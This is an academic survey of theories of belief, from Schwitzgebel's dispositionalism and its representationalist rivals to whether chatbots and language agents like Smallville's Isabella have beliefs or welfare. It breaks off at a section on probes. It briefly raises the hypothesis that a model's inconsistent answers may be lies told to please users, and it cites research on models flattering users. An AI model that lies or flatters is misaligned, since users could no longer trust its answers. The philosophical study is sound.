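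Schwitzgebel objects that this abandons Presence, because no separate part of the map has the content that there is beer in the fridge. One can only derive that content from the map, and one can also derive from it many things that the map's owner doesn't believe. If the map includes a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but an owner who knows no geometry doesn't believe that.

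The map would also be too complex for Cynthia to think about all at once, because working memory holds very little. She would have to attend to certain parts, and then we would have to ask which parts, much as we had to ask which sentences.

Cynthia knows other things about her kitchen too. There is ketchup in the fridge, her roommate loves ketchup, the fridge is near the table, the table came from Ikea, and the nearest Ikea is thirty miles west. Schwitzgebel says that the representationalist has to choose between three accounts of how she stores all this:

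1. She has a separate representation for each matter. We are then back with a vast number of similar representations, some exact set of which must have been active when she stood up.
2. She has representations that overlap. This raises the same question and adds a speculative theory about how they overlap.
3. She has one representation of the whole world. It is then active whenever she thinks about anything, and it no longer makes sense to say that she retrieves one belief and combines it with another.

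The second option seems better than Schwitzgebel allows. A woman looking at a street map may attend to the area around the station without reading an exact list of sentences off it. Cynthia might likewise attend roughly to the refrigerator door. A representationalist who says this must give up Specificity as Schwitzgebel defines it, but can still say that Cynthia has stored something and used part of it. The argument therefore works better against stored sentences than against stored maps.

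Dispositionalists don't have to choose, since they make no claim about what is stored. Schwitzgebel compares attributing a belief to sketching the outline of a complicated figure. One can call Italy boot-shaped or trace every inlet on its coast, and neither is the only correct description. Similarly, Cynthia's dispositions fit both the belief that there is beer in the fridge and the belief that there is Lucky Lager in the door.

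### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Cynthia presumably believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in her fridge. She would also agree that there are fewer than 101, fewer than a million, and so on without end. Like the beliefs about zebras that Dennett attributed to his audience, these can't all be stored separately in memory. From the late 1970s, representationalists such as Hartry Field and William Lycan dealt with such cases by distinguishing core beliefs, which a person has explicitly stored, from tacit beliefs, which she can quickly derive from those. If Cynthia has stored THERE ARE FOUR BOTTLES OF LUCKY LAGER IN THE REFRIGERATOR DOOR, and knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer, she can derive nearly everything else she believes about the beer.

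In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel says that this makes the standard case rare. If Cynthia had stored even one per cent of her billion beliefs about the beer, she would have ten million representations of one trivial matter, so she must have stored far fewer. Presence is therefore false of almost everything she believes.

The distinction may also credit people with too many beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a number divisible by 3. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But until they do the sum, most people are only disposed to believe this about 112 and don't yet believe it. Schwitzgebel adds that if a person has stored two contradictory beliefs, everything follows from them by the usual rules of logic, so she would tacitly believe everything.

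The point about contradictions is the weaker of the two. A representationalist can count only the conclusions that a person's mind would actually draw, and nobody who discovers that he has contradictory beliefs about a street in Princeton concludes that the moon is made of cheese. The representationalist could handle the 112 example by counting only the conclusions that a person reaches without deliberate calculation. That boundary would be vague, but dispositionalists have a vague boundary too, because they must say how long someone can hesitate over a question and still count as already believing the answer. This troubles them less because they hold that belief is generally vague, but the representationalist would face Fodor's difficulty again, because she would have defined most beliefs by what people are disposed to conclude.

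Finally, Schwitzgebel objects that nobody can tell which beliefs are core. Cynthia may have stored the sentence about beer and derived the one about Lucky Lager, or the other way round. He says cognitive science offers no evidence for a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for one.

### Eight planets, and fewer than 127

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already proposed a test. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel had asked whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, or fewer than 127, or that the number of planets is −i²e⁰√64, an elaborate way of writing eight. He meant the questions rhetorically, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could answer them. Inferring something usually takes longer than retrieving it. So if a woman has stored that there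 are eight planets but not that there are fewer than 127, she should confirm the statement about eight faster. If she has never learned what *i* means, she can't judge the elaborate statement until she does.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that retrieving a stored belief is not always faster than working out a new answer. A person may need longer to remember the password for a website she hasn't visited for years than to confirm that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush, even though she has probably never compared those numbers before. Response times depend on everything a person has to do to answer, including reading the question and pressing a button. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore make predictions only about relative speed. For example, they expect a person to retrieve a representation more easily if she has retrieved it before.

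Schwitzgebel replies that psychologists probably couldn't separate these effects from the time it takes to understand the words. They could look for extra activity in brain regions involved in inference, but those regions might be active for many other reasons.

The numbers in the example make the comparison difficult. In 1967, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people choose the larger of two digits faster when the digits are further apart. So a person may take less time to confirm that there are fewer than 127 planets than to confirm that there are fewer than nine, even if she has to infer both. But this finding also suggests that response times can reveal something about storage. If people had memorised the answer to every comparison, there would be no obvious reason for the distance between the numbers to matter, so they are apparently working the answers out.

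Researchers could remove the effect of wording by telling half of their participants that the fridge is to the left of the sink, and the other half that the sink is to the right of the fridge. Everyone would later judge both sentences. If each group judged the sentence they had heard faster, this couldn't be because one sentence is easier to read. But they might have remembered the words without storing the belief in that form.

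People often don't remember the exact words of a sentence they have heard. In 1972, John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks had people listen to sentences such as one about three turtles resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath them. Afterwards, many people thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath the log. They seldom made this mistake if the sentence had put the turtles beside the log. They seem to have remembered the scene, in which the fish is beneath both the turtles and the log, rather than either sentence. If Cynthia remembers her fridge in this way, there may be no answer as to which sentence is her core belief. This supports Schwitzgebel's doubts about the distinction, but it also suggests that people store something like a picture or a map.

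### Fading beliefs

Schwitzgebel's remaining objection, which he calls the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, concerns Discreteness and relies on in-between cases like those of Juliet and the forgotten telephone number. In one of his examples, a student learns that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in passage 6A1 of the *Mengzi*, and gradually forgets it over several decades. Schwitzgebel also describes a range of people from convinced white supremacists to convinced egalitarians, with no point at which the racist belief suddenly disappears.

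Representationalists can say that the student still has the representation and is losing access to it. *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, Ludwig's lecture slides on the chapter, gives Schwitzgebel's reply. Unless people never lose a representation, this one must vanish at some moment. And if the student sincerely says that she has no idea whom Mengzi debated, and usually can't recall it, it is hard to accept that she still has the belief merely because a trace survives in her brain.

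A representationalist could also say that the student loses the belief in pieces. She forgets the passage number but still believes that Mengzi debated Gaozi, and later believes only that he debated somebody. Each of these beliefs is either stored or not, but the change looks gradual because there are several of them. Racist beliefs might fade similarly if a person holds many separate ones, about intelligence, honesty, crime and so on, and gives them up one at a time. This seems plausible for some cases. But then the general belief that white people are superior is not any one of the stored beliefs, and we would attribute it to someone based on the overall pattern, as dispositionalists do.

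Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, argues that even Fodor's version of representationalism can allow for degrees of belief, and proposes a mixed view that he calls dispositional representationalism. "Degrees of belief" usually refers to how confident people are. A theory of confidence doesn't automatically explain the student's case, because she may have been quite certain of the fact whenever she could recall it.

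### How much a representationalist has to accept

Representationalists don't have to accept all four commitments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they disagree about what representations are and what else a creature needs in order to believe something. In *industrial grade realism about beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argued that weaker versions explain less. If the stored item has a very different content from "there is beer in the fridge", representationalists can no longer explain Joe's trip to the kitchen by saying that he retrieved that content. This explanation was the theory's main attraction.

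Mandelbaum preferred the strong version. Schwitzgebel had called it old-fashioned, a product of the computer science of the 1970s and 1980s that fits poorly with artificial neural networks. Mandelbaum answered that the language of thought was coming back. Some psychologists who model reasoning with probabilities now assume that people frame their hypotheses in such a language, and his student Nicolas Porot had argued that even insects have one. Mandelbaum did not think neural networks were a good model of the human mind, though he admitted this was "a statement of faith".

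In the 2022 version of *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel repeated the challenge that a representationalist who counts the representation as present whenever the dispositions are differs from him only in vocabulary, while one who says exactly how it must be stored is making a risky guess about the brain. But scientists often make risky guesses, and a theory is not worse because it could turn out to be false. Schwitzgebel's three problems show that nobody has yet worked out the details of the strong version, and that it is probably wrong about ordinary sentences like "there is beer in the fridge". They don't show that people can believe things without storing any representations.

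### What a questionnaire can show

Psychologists often try to find out what people believe by asking them. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel argues that whether this works depends on what belief is. Intellectualists hold that a person who sincerely says P believes it, or very nearly does. Pragmatists hold that to believe P fully, she must also act accordingly. Schwitzgebel, a pragmatist, concludes that people can be wrong about their own beliefs. For example, a father may sincerely say that his children's happiness matters more than their marks at school, yet be cheerful or gloomy depending on their marks.

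His example of a questionnaire is a short values survey that asks people how important certain things are to them, including power ("social power, authority, wealth"). This is an excellent method if a person's values are whatever she sincerely says they are, but if they depend on how she lives, we have reason to doubt that she knows the answer.

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. He later wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90 per cent of those that replied said no. The replies were a poor guide to how the businesses had treated the couple, but that treatment may not reveal what the staff believed. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, and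 a clerk with strong prejudices may still be polite to a well-dressed couple standing in front of him. A dispositionalist would want to know how the clerk behaves and feels in many other situations.

Representationalists also have reasons to distrust questionnaires. On Mandelbaum's view, someone who hears that dogs are made of paper goes on believing it even after rejecting it, and no questionnaire would detect this belief. A questionnaire would also miss a belief that is kept in a separate store and guides what a person does but not what she says. So the case against relying on questionnaires rests mainly on pragmatism, which Schwitzgebel treats as a separate issue from the dispute over dispositions and representations. To learn more about what someone believes, a pragmatist dispositionalist would observe more of the person's life, while a representationalist would look for an experiment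 that reveals the hidden belief.

Dispositionalists and representationalists may also disagree about children. Developmental psychologists argue over when children learn that objects continue to exist out of sight, or that other people can have false beliefs. Some think the usual tests are too hard and hide what young children know, while others think the easier tests overstate it. Schwitzgebel's *Gradual Belief Change in Children* (1999) argued that researchers largely overlook the periods when a child is in between understanding something and not understanding it. On this view, good tests should give different ages, because a child acquires the dispositions one by one. If a child instead stores a particular representation on a particular day, at most one of the ages can be right. But a representationalist could accept the different ages by saying that the child can use the new representation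 for some tasks before others.

### Choosing a concept of belief

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021), Schwitzgebel argues that we should choose the concept of belief that directs our attention to what matters most. He thinks that is how people live, which includes more than what they are prepared to say. He discusses a woman who says that junk food is unhealthy but often eats it. If she keeps it out of the house, feels guilty when she gives in and asks her friends to help her stop, she has many of the dispositions that go with the belief. If she only says that it is unhealthy, she doesn't fully believe it.

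He wrote this mainly against intellectualists, but he uses the same reasoning against representationalists, as in the case of Alpha-1.

One objection is that if Schwitzgebel is recommending a useful meaning for "belief", he has changed the subject and may have told us nothing about what beliefs are. In 2006, for example, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. They had good reasons, but they did not discover that Pluto had never been a planet in the old sense of the word. Schwitzgebel would reply that "belief" never had one settled meaning. People sometimes use "believe" for what someone says and sometimes for how she lives, so a philosopher who wants a precise account has to choose.

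Devin Curry made a related objection in the comments on the 2022 post. He agreed that dispositionalism captures what most people care about when they talk about belief, but said it misses what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum care about in their work. Schwitzgebel answered that he was glad they were doing that work but wished they wouldn't call its subject "belief". He conceded that if Mandelbaum were completely right about how the mind is built, scientists would have a stronger reason to use the word in Mandelbaum's way. In a 2016 post, also called *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he had gone further and said he would give up dispositionalism if researchers could point to the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

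This is a surprising concession from someone who thinks Alpha-1 is a believer whatever its insides are like. If we care about belief because we care what people will do and feel, a discovery about human memory shouldn't change what belief is. The concession makes more sense if the choice of concept always depends on what we need it for, since a successful science of stored beliefs would give us a new need.

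### Whether "belief" names one kind of thing

Curry had earlier suggested that the word "belief" might apply to two things. One is the pattern of action and feeling that people have in mind when they talk about one another. The other, if representationalists are right, is a state with a particular function in the mind. Mandelbaum called the suggestion "totally reasonable" and said that he didn't much care about defining belief. He wanted to know whether anything in cognitive science is similar enough to what people ordinarily call belief to explain why everyday talk about it works so well, but different enough to explain why such talk sometimes fails. Schwitzgebel was also sympathetic, but he would still define belief by the pattern of action and feeling.

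An eliminativist can draw a more radical conclusion from the same work, that there may be no beliefs if nothing has all the features people expect of them. People ordinarily seem to assume that a belief is a lasting state of a person, with a definite content, that explains what she does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that their theory will often conflict with everyday judgments about who believes what. Schwitzgebel's patterns fit those judgments better, but they have vague boundaries and he doesn't claim that they are the mechanisms behind behaviour. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had argued for the same conclusion from a theory about memory that might be false, but this version doesn't depend on any one theory of memory.

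Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, another chapter of *The Nature of Belief*, come close to this position. They criticise both dispositionalism and representationalism, and propose that when we say what someone believes, we use a simplified model of her unconscious dispositions rather than report a robust, enduring state. They think such models are essential for understanding what people do, so they don't suggest that we stop talking about beliefs. An economist's model of a market may be useful in the same way, even though its traders are better informed than any real trader.

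The eliminativist's argument depends on how much the ordinary idea of belief requires. "Jade" turned out to name two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and jewellers did not conclude that there is no jade. If "belief" covers both a way of living and a kind of stored information, we can keep using the word and say which we mean when it matters. The case for eliminating beliefs would be stronger if people could not give up the idea that a belief is a single inner cause, but Curry's review of the evidence suggests that nobody has shown people hold that idea.

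## Which theories of belief allow that AI systems believe things

Whether an AI system believes anything depends on the system as well as on the theory of belief. A plain chatbot is a language model that only produces text in reply to messages and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that gives it a written memory and often tools such as a web browser. Many commercial chatbots now have some memory and some tools, so they fall between the two.

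Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their main example from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short text describing its job, relationships and goals. The program records the resident's observations as English sentences in a file called the memory stream. It uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to identify which memories are important and relevant, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day. It saves the conclusions and plans in the same file.

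One agent in the town, Isabella, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went around inviting the others, asked what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into its plan.

### Acting as if something were true

Narrow dispositionalists leave feelings out of the definition of belief. Ruth Barcan Marcus held in 1990 that to believe something is to be disposed, given one's desires and circumstances, to act as if it were so. Suppose Isabella's file lists the café as the party's location. Isabella will send guests there, and will choose the café when deciding where to put up decorations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents like Isabella have beliefs and desires on every viable version of narrow dispositionalism. Interpretationists should agree, because it would be hard to describe what Isabella's many conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

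Plain chatbots are a harder case for both theories, because it is less clear that they act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong, mainly because of experiments that read and alter a model's activations, but they find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

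They don't think it matters much that a chatbot can only produce text, since a person who could act only by typing might still have beliefs and desires. Text also allows strategic behavior. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had chatbots play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. One model tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. This may show that the model took the other player's position into account, or only that the earlier text in its context window changed what it was likely to write next.

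Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious difficulty. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs and desires that explains all its answers. They suggest that each conversation may be a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Alternatively, the model may always have the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and its contradictory answers may be lies. The lying explanation has the same problem as the case of Dora and her umbrella, because any answer fits any belief given a suitable desire. It would need other evidence, such as evidence from the model's internal states.

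Their 2024 preprint had already reached the same conclusion. The published version adds a passage on coding agents, which divide a large task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein call this "striking new evidence", but they have doubts about it because users set the agents' goals, each session begins with no memory of earlier ones, and, as Raphaël Millière has argued, training seems to produce a patchwork of competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of goals.

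The doubts about goals set by users and about memory seem weak. An employee who does what she is told still has beliefs about her work. A man with severe amnesia still has beliefs about the room he is in, and Isabella does have a lasting memory. The doubt about competing tendencies is more serious because it raises the problem of instability again. The preprint also stated that a model with both representations and dispositions to act would have beliefs and desires. The published introduction omits this sentence, so the published claim seems slightly weaker.

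### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's wide version of dispositionalism includes feelings, so on his view neither the chatbot nor Isabella could fully believe anything without being conscious. In his 2026 article on superficialism, he says most scientists and most of the public think no AI system is yet meaningfully conscious. He expects this agreement to break down, and not to return for a long time, because every test for consciousness relies on assumptions that some experts reject.

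Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that feelings belong in the definition of belief. They say that if aliens visited us, we could know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel replies to this kind of doubt by asking why we care what people believe. A woman wants to know what her friend silently thinks of her new boyfriend's clothes, as well as what the friend will say about them. This is a good reason to include feelings when we talk about friends, but a weaker one for a machine that we use only to find the right drawer.

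Schwitzgebel accepts that people will need some way of talking about such machines. He therefore introduces belief*, which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. Roughly, a language model believes* P if:

- it consistently says P, or something similar, when someone asks about P;
- it often brings in P when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, claims not to know P, or denies what plainly follows from P;
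- it draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs*, when they matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

When Schwitzgebel proposed the idea in 2023, he used GPT-4 as his example. The model contradicted him when he suggested that Nice was the capital of France, and it could recommend other places to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He concluded that it might believe* that Paris is the capital. He did not think it believed* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, because its answers about this were inconsistent. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about manganese, and it gave both iron and cobalt in a single reply. Newer models have replaced both models, so the examples explain the concept but don't show what today's models believe*.

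Schwitzgebel predicts that "believe" will eventually come to mean what "believe*" means now, so the asterisk will no longer be needed. Suppose a nursing robot leaves a patient's pills in a drawer, and somebody moves them while the robot is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks who moved them. People will naturally say that the robot thought the pills were there.

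Belief* is very close to what narrow dispositionalists already call belief. Schwitzgebel could therefore agree with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini about everything Isabella is disposed to do, and disagree with them mainly about the word "belief". Belief* also requires very little. Block's look-up machine would probably have it, because Schwitzgebel defines the cognitive dispositions in his list by their connections with behaviour.

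The article is part of an exchange with Krzysztof Posłajko, who wrote *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). Posłajko thinks that ordinary people regard beliefs as stored inner states that cause behaviour. He thinks they may be mistaken, but that it can still be true and useful to say what someone believes. Schwitzgebel argues that Posłajko should welcome the idea that machines have beliefs, because if no deep fact settles what "belief" means, people can extend the word to robots whenever that is convenient.

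Schwitzgebel disagrees with Posłajko about how ordinary people understand belief. He thinks their idea of it contains conflicting strands. We say that someone acted "because" she believed something, but we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. In his reply, *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko defends his account of what ordinary people assume. If he is right, applying the word "belief" to robots without asking about their inner states would change the word's meaning more than Schwitzgebel supposes.

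### Sentences in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is hard to deny that Isabella has beliefs in Fodor's sense. The sentences in the file are true or false, and they affect what the agent does in roughly the way common sense expects beliefs to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, with English as their language of thought.

The file is about as close to a literal belief box as anything could be. It even fits some claims that Schwitzgebel finds implausible about people. A sentence is either in the file or not, and an engineer could see exactly which sentences the program retrieved before Isabella spoke to a neighbour.

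But a Smallville agent has only one box, its file, whereas Schiffer's metaphor has separate boxes for beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agent desires P if its file contains a sentence of the form "You desire that P". A critic could object that this sentence is only a belief about what the agent desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the sentence leads the agent to pursue P, as a desire does.

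Most of what Isabella takes for granted is also missing from the file. Presumably the file doesn't include the sentence "A party needs guests." If the agent acts as if this were true, that is because of the language model's weights. The model also does the reasoning. The program gives it some sentences, and it writes what is likely to come next. Whether it reasons by anything like Fodor's rules of inference depends on what happens inside the model.

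One might also object that a file is only a diary. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that if he relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory, he believes what is written in it. Someone who rejects this about Otto will probably reject it about Isabella, and even someone who accepts it might hesitate about her, because Otto understands what he reads and it is not obvious that the language model does.

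The plain chatbot has no file, so a representationalist has to look for its beliefs in the weights and activations. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to settle whether it has any, because researchers can inspect every part of a language model, which they can't do with a human brain. But a representation may not count as a belief if it guides the model's answers when a question is worded one way but not another.

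### Laws made for human beings

A psychofunctionalist would ask whether Isabella follows the laws of human belief, such as those that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum proposed. Nothing in the design of Smallville makes the agent uncomfortable when two sentences in the file conflict. The program favours memories it has retrieved recently, which resembles their law that the more people use a belief, the more easily they recall it. But overall the agent works very differently from a person, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect that a psychofunctionalist may deny that it has beliefs.

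In 1978, Ned Block called psychofunctionalism chauvinistic for this reason, since it would also deny beliefs to creatures like his Martians. (He thought that functionalists who relied on common sense had the opposite problem, which he called liberalism, because they would attribute minds to things that have none.)

A psychofunctionalist can avoid the charge by using only very general laws, such as that perception produces beliefs and that beliefs combine with desires to produce action. But these laws are already common knowledge, so her view would hardly differ from common-sense functionalism. Alternatively, she can accept that Martians lack beliefs, just as Twin Earth lacks water, and say that Martians have something similar.

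Schwitzgebel argues that requiring a particular inner architecture for belief would make "belief" a less useful word. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, thinks and feels the same way about them, but has a different inner architecture, so we say that he "schmelieves" it. We would then want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and would use it far more often, since we seldom know anything about a new acquaintance's architecture. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" always meant what this third word would mean, or should have.

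This is a good reply to a psychofunctionalist who claims to say what belief is in general, but it doesn't affect one who only wants to study human belief, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mostly do. Nobody can yet use the proposed laws to rule out belief in a machine, because psychologists still disagree about whether people obey several of them.

| Theory | Does a plain chatbot have beliefs? | Does Isabella? |
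|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Probably, on subjects where its answers are stable | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | In between at best, unless it is conscious | In between at best, unless it is conscious |
| Interpretationism | Only if its answers are steady enough to suggest goals | Yes |
| Representationalism | Yes, if something inside it has the right content and reliably guides what it writes | Yes, if the sentences in the file mean something to the agent |
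| Psychofunctionalism | Probably not | Probably not |

### Predicting the next word

Some people think none of this applies to language models. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan warns that conversation with a chatbot can create the illusion of a thinking creature. He argues that, strictly speaking, a language model only calculates which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A bare language model also lacks a believer's ability to check opinions against the world.

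Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model can do nothing but predict words because its makers trained it to do that. The goal of training doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people do much else besides reproduce. Developers also train chatbots further, to be helpful and accurate.

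Henry Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), argues that a mechanical description of a model rules out mental states only if the mental concepts are "deep", meaning that they depend on how a system works inside. He thinks belief and desire are "shallow". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also accepts beliefs and desires in language models but urges more caution about consciousness. A representationalist will reply that belief is deep, so Shevlin's argument answers Shanahan only for those who already hold a superficial theory of belief.

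Shanahan's point about checking opinions against the world is the stronger part of his case, and it doesn't depend on the claim that models only predict words. It applies less to an agent that can look something up and discover that it was wrong.

At the other extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we can simply see that chatbots answer questions. They hold that only a creature with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, and conclude that chatbots have both. A sceptic can accept that answering in the full sense requires beliefs, but deny that chatbots answer in that sense. We say that a cash machine "refuses" a card, for example, without supposing that it has intentions.

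### Can a model be under an obligation?

If Joe believes there is beer in the fridge and there is none, he has made a mistake, but he hasn't if he only imagines it. Many philosophers conclude that belief is subject to a norm, for example that we ought to believe only what is true.

Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that if there is such a norm, language models can't have beliefs because of the way they are built. She thinks this follows even if the norm is merely part of the concept of belief, as the rule that bishops move diagonally is part of the concept of chess. Her conclusion doesn't follow if there are no norms of belief at all, a view Papineau (2013) defends in *There Are No Norms of Belief*. He says that advice about what to believe always rests on more general considerations, such as moral or personal value.

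Grace Helton argued in 2018 that a state its owner can't revise isn't a belief. Her reasoning is that anyone who has a belief is obliged to change it when there is strong evidence against it, and nobody is obliged to do what she can't do. This argument suggests how the structure of a model might matter. Suppose a chatbot gives a museum's old address because of its weights. When a user tells it that the museum has moved, it uses the new address for the rest of the conversation. The next user gets the old address, because the weights haven't changed.

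Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the chatbot did change its mind during the conversation, and that people forget things too. They add that Helton's argument might allow models to have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones. Schwitzgebel counts only lasting states as beliefs, so on his view such models would still have no beliefs. Helton's argument doesn't apply to Isabella, because the program can add the correction to the file and use it the next day.

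Leighton (2025) distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible to them, and argues that language models are only sensitive to them. The distinction is about taking part in language. One might argue that belief also requires responsibility to norms, but a dog isn't responsible to norms either, and most people would say that a dog can believe its owner is at the door.

If the norm requires only that a state can be mistaken, language models may satisfy it too. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that training for factual accuracy can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. A state with that function is mistaken when it represents the world wrongly. To exclude models but not dogs, the norm must require more than the possibility of error but less than responsibility. Evolutionary selection for accurate information,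 which animals need to survive, doesn't seem to separate them from models, because training for accuracy is also a kind of selection.

### Which thing would have the beliefs?

A chatbot will normally say that the earth is round, but it will say that the earth is flat if a user asks it to play a member of a flat-earth society. The weights are the same in both conversations, so if the weights are what holds beliefs, they seem to believe both claims or neither.

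In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers considers several candidates for what we are talking to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists them as the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of the model, and a "thread". The hardware is a poor candidate because companies run copies of a model on many machines. Different machines may write successive replies in one conversation, and one machine may serve many users at once.

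Chalmers prefers the thread, a virtual entity held together by the memory of a single conversation. An online shopping basket similarly remains the same basket even if different computers handle each click. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to the thread, which lets him discuss how it behaves without deciding whether it really believes anything. Congdon objects that philosophers must eventually decide. That is true, but they can reasonably ask first what the beliefs would belong to.

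Smallville supports Chalmers's choice. All the residents ran on the same language model weights, but each had its own file, so if Isabella knew about the party and a neighbour didn't, the difference was in their files.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest that personas matter too, drawing on research into "persona vectors" by Runjin Chen and colleagues. These researchers get a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and then its opposite, and compare the model's internal activations in the two cases. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they can use to detect the trait or change how strongly the model shows it. A persona may therefore correspond to a region of that space.

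Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help with French, and then gets it to talk like a pirate. On one view, the conversation itself has the beliefs, so there is one believer throughout. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains that Beckmann and Butlin compare two other views. On the instance-persona view, the assistant and the pirate are separate candidates for having beliefs, each lasting for part of the conversation. On the model-persona view, the assistant in this conversation and in a million others with the same model is a single candidate. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary and don't claim to have settled the question.

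How much instability matters depends on what counts as the believer. If the believer is a single conversation, it only has to be consistent for an hour or so, and what the model says to other users is irrelevant. If it is a persona that appears in many conversations, it must give much the same answers in all of them.

If the assistant and the pirate are both roles, perhaps only whatever plays them could have beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) considers two friends, Callum and Roberta, who each play a character in a game. An interpretationist can predict everything they do by attributing beliefs to the two friends, and gains nothing by adding two more minds for the characters. Roberta's queen, for instance, has Roberta's sense of humour. But Shevlin points out that comparisons with role-play usually assume there is a player. If a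 language model has no steady beliefs of its own behind the characters, an interpretationist may have to attribute beliefs to the characters or to nothing.

### Beliefs, desires and welfare

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini care about belief and desire because they bear on welfare, which is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. On the desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what she wants. If the agent Isabella wants a party and it takes place, her life has gone slightly better. On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and achievement, are good for anyone who has them. Knowledge is usually thought to require belief, so whether an AI system has beliefs matters to its welfare on these theories too.

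According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter for welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on this view, language agents probably have no welfare if pleasure is a kind of feeling. But some philosophers hold that an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it. If they are right, an agent with suitable representations and desires might have pleasures.

A theory of belief and desire matters in practice because it can affect whether we think an AI agent has welfare. A narrow dispositionalist who accepts the desire-satisfaction theory should conclude that the agent Isabella has welfare, whether or not it is conscious. A wide dispositionalist who thinks Isabella isn't conscious would probably say that it has at most borderline desires, and so at most borderline welfare.

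The argument may also imply that simple programs have welfare. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's definitions, a simple program that learns by trial and error can have beliefs and desires, but it is hard to believe that its life goes better when it wins at a video game. A defender could reply that only some desires count toward welfare. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks that only attraction matters to welfare, so someone with a compulsion to turn on radios gains nothing by turning them on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it reasons from its basic goals to that action. Isabella would meet this condition, but a critic could object that attraction is a feeling.

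They argue that we should take into account the possibility that language agents have welfare, because we don't know which theories of mind and welfare are correct. They don't claim to have proved that language agents have it. We would also need to know what has the welfare. A popular chatbot produces millions of short-lived subjects every day if each conversation is a separate subject, but there may be only one if the subject is a persona shared by all those conversations.

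## Looking for beliefs inside language models

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a chatbot can record all of its weights and activations, but they still have to work out what those numbers mean.

A language model processes each word of a sentence in a series of steps called layers. For each word, each layer produces a list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long. The list for the last word also draws on the words before it, so it may carry information about the whole sentence. A probe is a small separate program that uses only such a list to classify the sentence, for example as true or false.

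### How a probe works

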